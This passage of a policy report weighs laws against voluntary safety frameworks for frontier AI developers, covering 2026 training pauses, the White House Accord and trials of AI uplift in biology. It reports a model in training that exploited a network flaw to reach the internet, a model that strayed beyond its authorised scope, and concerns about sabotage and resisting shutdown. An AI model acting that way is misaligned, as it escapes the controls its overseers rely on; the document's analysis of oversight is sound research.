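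The likelihood and severity estimates also cannot be combined into a 40 to 50 per cent chance of hundreds of deaths. The likelihood estimates refer to harm of A$20 million or more, which a single bad ransomware attack could cause, while the severity estimates refer to how bad the harm might be if it occurred. An expert could have had ordinary cybercrime in mind when estimating likelihood and an engineered virus when estimating severity. Because cyber attacks and biological weapons are grouped under one heading, the combined figure also doesn't show how likely the experts thought a biological attack was.

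Good Ancestors asked about the adequacy of "current government measures", which could include funding, testing and diplomacy as well as law. In the press release, this became a finding that "current laws" were inadequate. Australia had no AI safety institute at the time, and an expert might have given a low rating for that reason alone. The survey came before the National AI Plan and the agent break-ins of 2026, so the same people might answer differently now.

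To establish that a law has a gap, a lawyer would have to take a particular scenario, find the statutes that might apply, and check whom they bind and what triggers the duty. Even a perfectly chosen panel could not establish a gap. The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney recommended a quick version of this legal analysis to the Productivity Commission, covering only the areas of greatest risk. The Treasury's review of consumer law was closer to this kind of analysis. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the Treasury expected court decisions to settle some of the remaining uncertainty.

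Some of Good Ancestors' legal claims are better evidence of a gap than any of the percentages, because a lawyer could check them. It wrote in August 2025 that no Australian regulation required anyone to assess a model for dangerous information or prohibited the release of a model that contained it. It also noted that computer crime offences may not apply when an honest user's AI agent breaks into a system, because the agent performs the act and the user lacks criminal intent. In The Strategist, it added that Australia's critical infrastructure law covers AI facilities only if they serve the government or other critical infrastructure.

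Other surveys also find concern about dangerous capabilities, but less agreement on priorities and remedies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The 272 participants rated 24 risks in late 2025, and dangerous capabilities were among the five they expected to cause the most severe harm within five years. Yet when they named their top three concerns, the leading choice, weapons and cyber attacks, got only 26.8 per cent, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

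Experts who worry about AI may still disagree about how to regulate it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers responses from 111 national security practitioners and had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the practitioners were split, with only about a quarter favouring federal requirements that apply across sectors. The Stress Test is therefore good evidence that a varied group of specialists saw serious unmanaged threats, but it does little to support any particular law.

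### Rules based on a model's capabilities

Advocates of developer duties disagree about which developers a law should cover. One approach is to regulate a model once it has a specified dangerous ability. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, proposes a version of this in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, where Congress would supervise access to AI that can design biological material and require security tests for systems that act autonomously. What he calls "boring AI", such as scheduling and business software, would stay under existing law. The Future of Life Institute proposed a broader scheme for the most advanced general-purpose systems, with assessment, audits and licences before release and monitoring afterwards.

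The main objection to legal duties is that nobody knows quite how to define the threshold that triggers them. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which gathered 166 experts' views on 98 statements, notes that it remains unclear which thresholds are appropriate or how to set them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that abilities are hardest to measure during training, when the dangerous ones are likely to appear. They also argue that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it.

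A legislature can largely remove that incentive by splitting the rule into two parts. The first would require developers to test their models if they meet an easily observed criterion, and the second would base the required safeguards on the test results. A developer could not then avoid the law by remaining ignorant, but it could still test carelessly, so the law would also have to cover the quality of testing.

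Computing power used in training has usually been the easy measure for deciding which models to regulate, but Wang and colleagues criticise it as a poor stand-in for harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in September 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, the vetoed California bill. Regulators would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. A developer near the threshold could choose an accounting method that kept its model below it.

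### Rules for the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid these measurement problems by regulating large AI companies rather than individual models, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on computing power. Either way, a company's annual budget is easier to track than the design of its latest model, and the law would not cover small developers.

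Proponents of legal duties on AI developers compare these companies with banks and drug manufacturers. American law regulates medicines mostly product by product, because a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous if the manufacturer is later mismanaged. A bank's products can quickly become risky if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank as a whole. AI developers are more like banks, because they update their models, run them for customers and use them internally, so a failure anywhere in the company can affect every product.

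Supervision of the company would also cover dangers that a rule about individual models would miss. A disloyal employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that reviews new releases. Two models could be dangerous only in combination, such as a capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it, and the company is the only place where anyone could see both.

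A spending threshold could miss dangerous models from developers that spend little. Frazier points to DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that built an advanced open-weight model for comparatively little money. A specialised biology model from a small laboratory might cost far less than any sensible threshold. Splitting work among several firms could also keep each below the threshold, although Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for treating closely related companies as one.

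They reply that entity-based regulation need not be the only kind. They are open to some rules on use and to combined triggers, in which a model's characteristics bring the whole company under supervision. New abilities often appear first at the companies with the most money, so supervising those companies would give governments warning before an ability becomes cheap to develop. It would not by itself stop a small laboratory from developing the same ability later.

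Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how demanding the duties should be. Their framework could be accepted both by people who want only disclosure and by people who want licences. This makes the framework easier to agree on but postpones the hardest political argument.

### General-purpose models as high-risk by default

In November 2024, an Australian Senate committee proposed a simpler way to decide which models to cover. It recommended a dedicated AI law for high-risk uses, with a list of those uses that would explicitly include general-purpose models such as large language models. *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, a chapter of the committee's report on adopting AI, describes frontier models as general-purpose systems whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety and global security. Examples include designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical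 software and evading human control.

A model is not really a use, so it fits awkwardly on a list of uses. But a list containing only familiar uses, such as medical diagnosis and hiring, would leave the model itself out. The committee's approach would give a developer duties from the start, without anyone having to predict what a particular customer would do with the model.

The Australian Government's industry department told the committee that the government, after consulting the public, had acknowledged that existing laws were not enough to guard against AI's potential risks. The government still relied on existing law when it replied to the committee in 2026.

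The strongest complaint about the Senate proposal is that it covers too much. A modest model that helps a charity answer emails would get the same label as a frontier model that can find unknown flaws in software. The Human Technology Institute, in a paper with the economic research institute e61, warns that prescriptive AI-specific rules can become inflexible and burdensome as technology changes. Frazier's concern about competition also applies, since large companies can afford lawyers and compliance departments that small developers cannot.

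One way to meet the complaint is to treat the label as a presumption, so that a developer could escape most duties by showing that its model lacks the dangerous abilities. Little evidence could be enough for a small model that is clearly less capable than frontier models. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the information. It also requires an authority with the skill to judge the evidence and the power to reject it. Australia's AI Safety Institute, as the government first set it up, did not have the power to reject such evidence.

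## The case for voluntary commitments, and how they have held up

Defenders of voluntary commitments agree that developers should test their models and limit the dangerous abilities they find. They doubt that a statute is the best way to achieve this, because the people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that trained it. The developer holds the training records, the unreleased versions and the test logs. A regulator would hardly have known where to look when Anthropic reviewed its own tests after the Hugging Face break-in. That review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and later turned up a fourth intrusion besides the three first reported, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier development.

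Companies can also revise a safety framework much faster than a parliament can amend a law. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Readers of the first version noticed that one threshold could refer either to faster progress in AI or to more productive researchers, and Anthropic corrected the wording in under six weeks. Britain's promised bill on frontier models had not appeared after more than two years.

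Britain's AI Security Institute can test models before release because developers let it, and a developer that expected a fine for whatever the testers found might show them as little as possible. But voluntary cooperation can be slow. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to open their models to the institute, but three had reportedly not done so by late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access has since improved.

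### From capability threshold to release

A safety framework is a set of if-then promises. The developer first describes a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires more protection. For biological weapons, the threshold might be the ability to help someone with modest training produce a known agent.

Employees, and sometimes outsiders, then try to draw that ability out of the model. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed lapses in this testing when it reviewed its first year under the policy. Some tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, and one round finished three days late. The company considered the resulting risk minimal.

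If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection against weapons misuse. It would vet customers who wanted less restricted access, filter requests and answers as they appeared, analyse suspicious conversations afterwards, and fix the filters quickly when somebody found a way round them. It planned separate measures to protect the model's parameters, since a thief could run the model without any filters.

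Someone in the company then decides whether the safeguards are good enough for release. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

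### What companies promised in Seoul

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. The idea spread through the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there and promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. They also promised to hold back models whose severe risks they could not reduce enough. The signatories included Google and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. An advantage of a voluntary agreement is that it could include all these companies, which no single parliament could have bound.

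*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve developers published frameworks after the summit. Two of the original signatories, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. The commitments set no penalty for signatories without a framework. Yoshua Bengio, lead author of the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments but told Tech Monitor (2024) that they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

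### The three leading frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it announced the second document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation and included practices beyond what the law requires.

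Google DeepMind's document is the Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares the three companies, and its last two rows give the judgements of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Threshold for producing novel chemical or biological weapons, revised in May 2026 | One of three areas in the Preparedness Framework | Threshold for misuse |
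| Cyber attacks | No threshold in the company's summaries of its revisions | "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework | Threshold for misuse |
| Loss of control | Threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, plus sabotage reports | Risk tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Provisions on misalignment and on models used inside the company |
| Promise to pause | Will consider a pause, depending on competitors | Can adjust requirements in response to competitors | Earlier promise effectively dropped |
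| Grade for the framework | B− | C+ | C |

Promises about biological weapons are the easiest to check. Anthropic aimed to build an in-house method of finding ways past its chemical and biological filters, at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Readers can tell what would count as success, although Anthropic made the comparison itself.

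Loss of control has no comparable measure. The institute's reviewers gave Anthropic and OpenAI a D+ and Google DeepMind a D for "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling much more capable AI. Much of the companies' work aims to detect misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, and the reviewers objected that detecting misalignment does not prevent it.

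Microsoft AI tried a more direct approach in September 2026. Under its draft code of conduct, described in *Who Can Say No?*, its models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without permission, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. These rules are clear, but nobody has yet found a reliable way to test whether a model obeys them.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

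Developers did stop work in 2026, somewhat to their own disadvantage. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 18 August it said that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards desired behaviour, for two weeks. Its later post *Path to Astra* says that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

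On 20 September an OpenAI model in training exploited a flaw in network settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The company has since disconnected frontier training from the live internet and built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.

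OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes to develop this documentation into safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, sets out precautions for each stage from research to public release.

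The August pause is the best evidence here that a written promise can influence a developer. The Preparedness Framework already required safeguards during development for a model at the critical level, and OpenAI acted within days of its own finding on its most important unreleased product. But the Hugging Face break-in had become public only weeks earlier, so fear of lawsuits and bad publicity also pushed OpenAI to act. OpenAI also began rewriting the framework just as Astra approached the threshold. The rewrite may make the rules stricter, but OpenAI alone decides what they require.

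The September pause and the shelved release are weaker evidence that voluntary commitments affect what companies do, because a company with no safety framework would also have good reasons not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions. Commitments would face a harder test if stopping were expensive, no incident had made headlines and a rival was about to release a competing model.

In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no particular danger had prompted the training delay. He announced it 11 days after the company went public, when investors might have preferred faster launches. The decision looks like genuine restraint, but Anthropic had by then withdrawn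 its firm promise to pause, and different managers could have chosen otherwise.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause development if the required safeguards were not ready.

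Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) said the rewrite would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes safety goals in a roadmap and estimates the risk from its models in regular reports, which can be reviewed externally. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw the change as a retreat, from a promise to pause alone to a promise to consider pausing under conditions that depend on rivals.

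The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that Anthropic could have written a conditional promise from the start if it had meant one. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the loss of firm commitments but preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet breach later.

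Both sides are partly right about what the old policy said, but the important fact for a government is that Anthropic could withdraw the promise at all. A country that had relied on the 2025 policy in place of a law would have lost that protection on 24 February, without a vote or any means of appeal.

Later versions restored a little outside control. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a say in choosing the company's board, the power to approve external reviewers and ask for extra reviews. Anthropic also clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, as any company is. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause.

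### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on how well they kept promises they made to the American government in 2023 and 2024. The six highest scorers, all with at least 66 per cent, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. Companies that signed first generally did better, even though the second group to sign also had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business practices better. If so, a high score partly reflects what a company would have done anyway.

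Stelling and colleagues assessed the commitments themselves, scoring the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which they considered natural in such a young field. They were more concerned that the commitments were vague, which made it hard to predict what a company would do or to establish whether it had kept its word.

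For the AI Safety Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index and is itself a campaigner, acknowledges that it had to assume the companies' own reports were truthful. The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in.

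In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how promises change between versions, which a single grade cannot show. He collected every version he could retrieve of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of successive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, the scope of a promise, its trigger or how strongly it bound the company. He then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn of the change and its direction.

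In eight of the pairs, the developer had published such an account. Zhu found 392 material changes in those pairs, and a reader could not have identified 252 of them (64 per cent) from the account. On a more lenient standard, which counts a change as identified if the developer at least mentioned the type of commitment, the figure falls to 118 (30 per cent). Across all 12 pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75 per cent) weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place. Developers left 70 per cent of weakening changes unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthening ones.

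Companies have not always clearly disclosed changes to their voluntary commitments, which matters for the case for relying on them. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but the next version of its policy kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. None of the 12 items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this. Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Readers could not have identified 58 of the 86 material changes in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy from the company's account.

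Zhu's numbers warrant some caution because language models did much of the coding, Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and no second person coded independently. When he gave a sample to two other models, they often disagreed with him about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. They largely agreed with him about whether changes weakened commitments, classing 77 and 78 per cent of the sampled changes as weakening, compared with his 85 per cent. The finding that most changes weaken commitments is therefore more reliable than the 64 per cent figure. Zhu also stresses that his data do not show developers' motives.

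None of these studies shows how often a commitment changed what a company did. Measuring that would require information from inside the company, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes outside checks on compliance as limited, with no standard external audit.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* explains, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

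1. Monitor frontier models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they do not break into other systems.
2. Have an internal team check that these controls work.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them too.
4. Give a committee of independent directors the reports and the job of seeing that the company fixes any problems.

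Unlike sector regulation, the accord covers training. It explicitly addresses biological and cyber risks, and touches on loss of control through monitoring of "alignment" and the promise about unauthorised access. But it sets no capability thresholds, so it does not specify how dangerous a model must be before a company has to hold it back.

The accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. Avani Desai, the head of a firm that sells AI assessments, asked who audits the auditors in the Fortune article *Schellman CEO* (2026). She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Under the four layers, the auditor's findings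 go to the company's board, and no one is required to inform the government or the public.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord's text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes, says it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

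### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei had made a more specific promise that Anthropic would give third-party evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported.

An outside tester usually sees a nearly finished model for a limited time. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, see how the company uses it internally and check whether managers act on bad results. Internal use is a known gap in oversight. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished testing one of its models only after a period of broad internal use.

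There are early signs of closer scrutiny. On 5 November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an independent assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). A tester of released products could not examine this, because it concerns work inside the company.

The pledge gives evaluators no legal right to enter, publish what they find or stop a training run. The company can end the arrangement, so an evaluator that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. The institute's reviewers thought that payment from OpenAI and Google DeepMind already limited the independence of the companies' outside testers.

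### When rivals make no promise

A safety promise is hardest to keep when competitors have not made the same one. Suppose two developers are finishing similar models and each needs three more months to complete its safeguards. If both wait, neither gains on the other. If only one waits, it may lose customers, staff and investors. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better commercially by releasing early, whatever the other does, even though both might prefer that both waited.

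A simple inequality helps to show what might change the outcome. Leaving aside its managers' own fear of a disaster, a developer has reason to keep a promise if

c < p × r,

where c is the cost of keeping it, p is the chance that outsiders notice a breach or a quiet retreat, and r is what the developer would lose if they did. A rival about to release a model raises c. Vague wording and incomplete lists of changes lower p. The managers' fear does matter, as Anthropic's delay in November suggests, but it is a personal motive that can leave with the person.

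Competitor clauses respond to this problem by making the promise conditional. Their defenders argue that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. This argument is serious, especially if the leader has some influence over how others behave. The institute's reviewers answered that such clauses encourage a race to the bottom, since each company can cite another's laxity to excuse its own. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. But none offered to go first, and they wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

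A reputation for safety can offset some of the disadvantages of keeping voluntary commitments. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this method but points out that Anthropic is also racing to build more capable AI, which pushes others to race too. Since November the company has also had to satisfy shareholders, who may value a quick release more than recruits value a careful one.

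Better information would raise p. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether the change strengthens or weakens it. Anthropic has published marked-up texts for five of its seven revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. Embedded evaluators could also notice broken promises that no document reveals and, if allowed to speak about them, report them.

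Developers could instead agree to slow down together, which would reduce c for all of them. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). An agreement to slow down would need a way to detect developers who break it, and competition authorities tend to be suspicious when rivals agree to delay their products.

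Amodei now wants legislation. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. According to Scripps News, he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, and for risk assessments that cover models used only inside a company. His request makes sense because a developer loses much less from a delay when its competitors must delay too, though an established developer may also welcome rules that its smaller rivals can barely afford.

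## Bioweapons assistance and the laws that touch it

The three leading developers all have a threshold for biological weapons in their safety frameworks, but researchers still disagree about uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone to make such a weapon. Uplift may differ between a novice and a trained biologist. Few people doubt that models know a great deal of biology. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures.

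Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who wants rules based on capabilities, argues in The Regulatory Review that AI could give small groups an ability that only state weapons programmes used to have. A government can more or less monitor a few states, he writes, but not every possible actor. Some evidence that models help novices comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues. On biology tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with models were substantially more accurate than novices with the internet alone. This result does not show whether models also help novices in the laboratory.

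### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in practice whether AI models help novices do biology. Between June and August 2025, they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial measured what the models could do, not how well the safeguards worked.

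The participants worked alone on five tasks over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Together the tasks resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus here was harmless. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the risk ratio:

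(4 ÷ 77) / (5 ÷ 76) ≈ 0.79

A ratio of 1 would mean the models made no difference. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes among the people with models would have put that group ahead.

The researchers had planned for far higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. With so few successes, they estimate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore much weaker evidence that models don't help than it would be in a trial where half the participants had finished.

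The secondary outcomes tended to favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people with models than without. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That is probably the best available estimate of uplift for novices in a laboratory, but the interval includes no effect.

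Participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, as they would in a real attempt. But they had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined person could keep trying.

### Wrong advice and unpractised hands

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models that do so well in written tests helped so little in the laboratory. A novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by watching and practising, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them grew more convinced that models would have helped.

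Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. Their team came from the biosecurity research group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They focused on one task that began with choices participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people with models as getting the first of these choices right. Only 12 of them finished the task, so the rest seemed to have failed at the hands-on work.

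According to the notebooks, however, only 29 of the 56 people had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, because the models had often given bad advice. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore 12 out of 29 (41 per cent), rather than 12 out of 56 (21 per cent). Rodriguez and colleagues present 41 per cent as an upper figure, since people with a bad plan might have failed even with a good one. Those who planned well may also have been more capable to begin with.

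They found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in 2025, and that they handle badly written questions better. This weakens the argument that a lack of hands-on skill will stop novices however good the advice becomes. But the finding comes from re-examining an old trial. No published laboratory trial appears to have given novices a 2026 model, so nobody knows how much the better advice would help them finish the work.

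### Threshold decisions and tests with experts

Anthropic and OpenAI acted before there was proof that their models helped people make biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a level that its Preparedness Framework applies to models that could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, and called the decision a precaution.

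Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons for people with basic training, and CB-2 covers help with novel weapons, for which the likely users are expert teams. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company updated CB-2 in 2026. In November, Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2.

thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the evidence behind that decision. Anthropic had experts carry out demanding projects with the model, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the virus project, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.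 Anthropic also observed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overrating how new a minor variation was.

These figures are estimates and opinions, without a control group like the one Hong and colleagues had. They suggest that the model saves experts a good deal of time but does not yet give them workable plans for something new. The blogger agrees with the decision on CB-2 but reasonably wants to know what result would have changed it. Unless a company states its threshold in advance, an outsider can't tell whether 15 days was close to it or far below it.

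The trial and the developers' tests can both be right. Hong and colleagues measured whether novices finished hands-on work more often with models from mid-2025. Anthropic tested how much a model from late 2026 helped experts search the literature and analyse data. Experts can ask precise questions and discard bad answers, and they already have the manual skill that the novices lacked. The trial is also consistent with the precautionary decisions of 2025, because the companies were acting on a risk they could not rule out, and the trial did not rule out a sizeable effect.

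The little public information about attempted misuse also involves trained people. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). One case involved a foreign military laboratory's research on a dangerous mosquito-borne virus (Barmann, *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, 2026). This is Anthropic's own account, and military laboratories also study viruses to protect soldiers from them.

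### Offences that depend on intent

Laws against biological weapons long predate language models. The Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty that opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons and requires them to enforce the ban at home. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974, Australia's Crimes (Biological Weapons) Act 1976 and section 175 of the US federal criminal code enforce it by making it a crime for anyone to develop, produce or acquire biological agents for weapons. The maximum sentence in Britain and the United States is life in prison.

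These offences apply to everyone, including a developer's staff. They can also apply well before an attack, because police can act before a weapon is finished, and attempt and conspiracy are also crimes. But prosecutors generally have to prove a hostile purpose. Chat records may provide good evidence of that purpose when a user asks a model for help and intends to act on it, but the developer that supplied the answer usually has no such purpose.

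Section 842(p) of the same code seems to cover the advice itself, because it forbids teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction. It applies only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime, or knows that the person being taught intends to use it that way. A developer knows that some of its millions of users are malicious, but not which ones, so it would probably not commit this offence by releasing a model with poor safeguards. None of these crimes requires a developer to test a model before releasing it.

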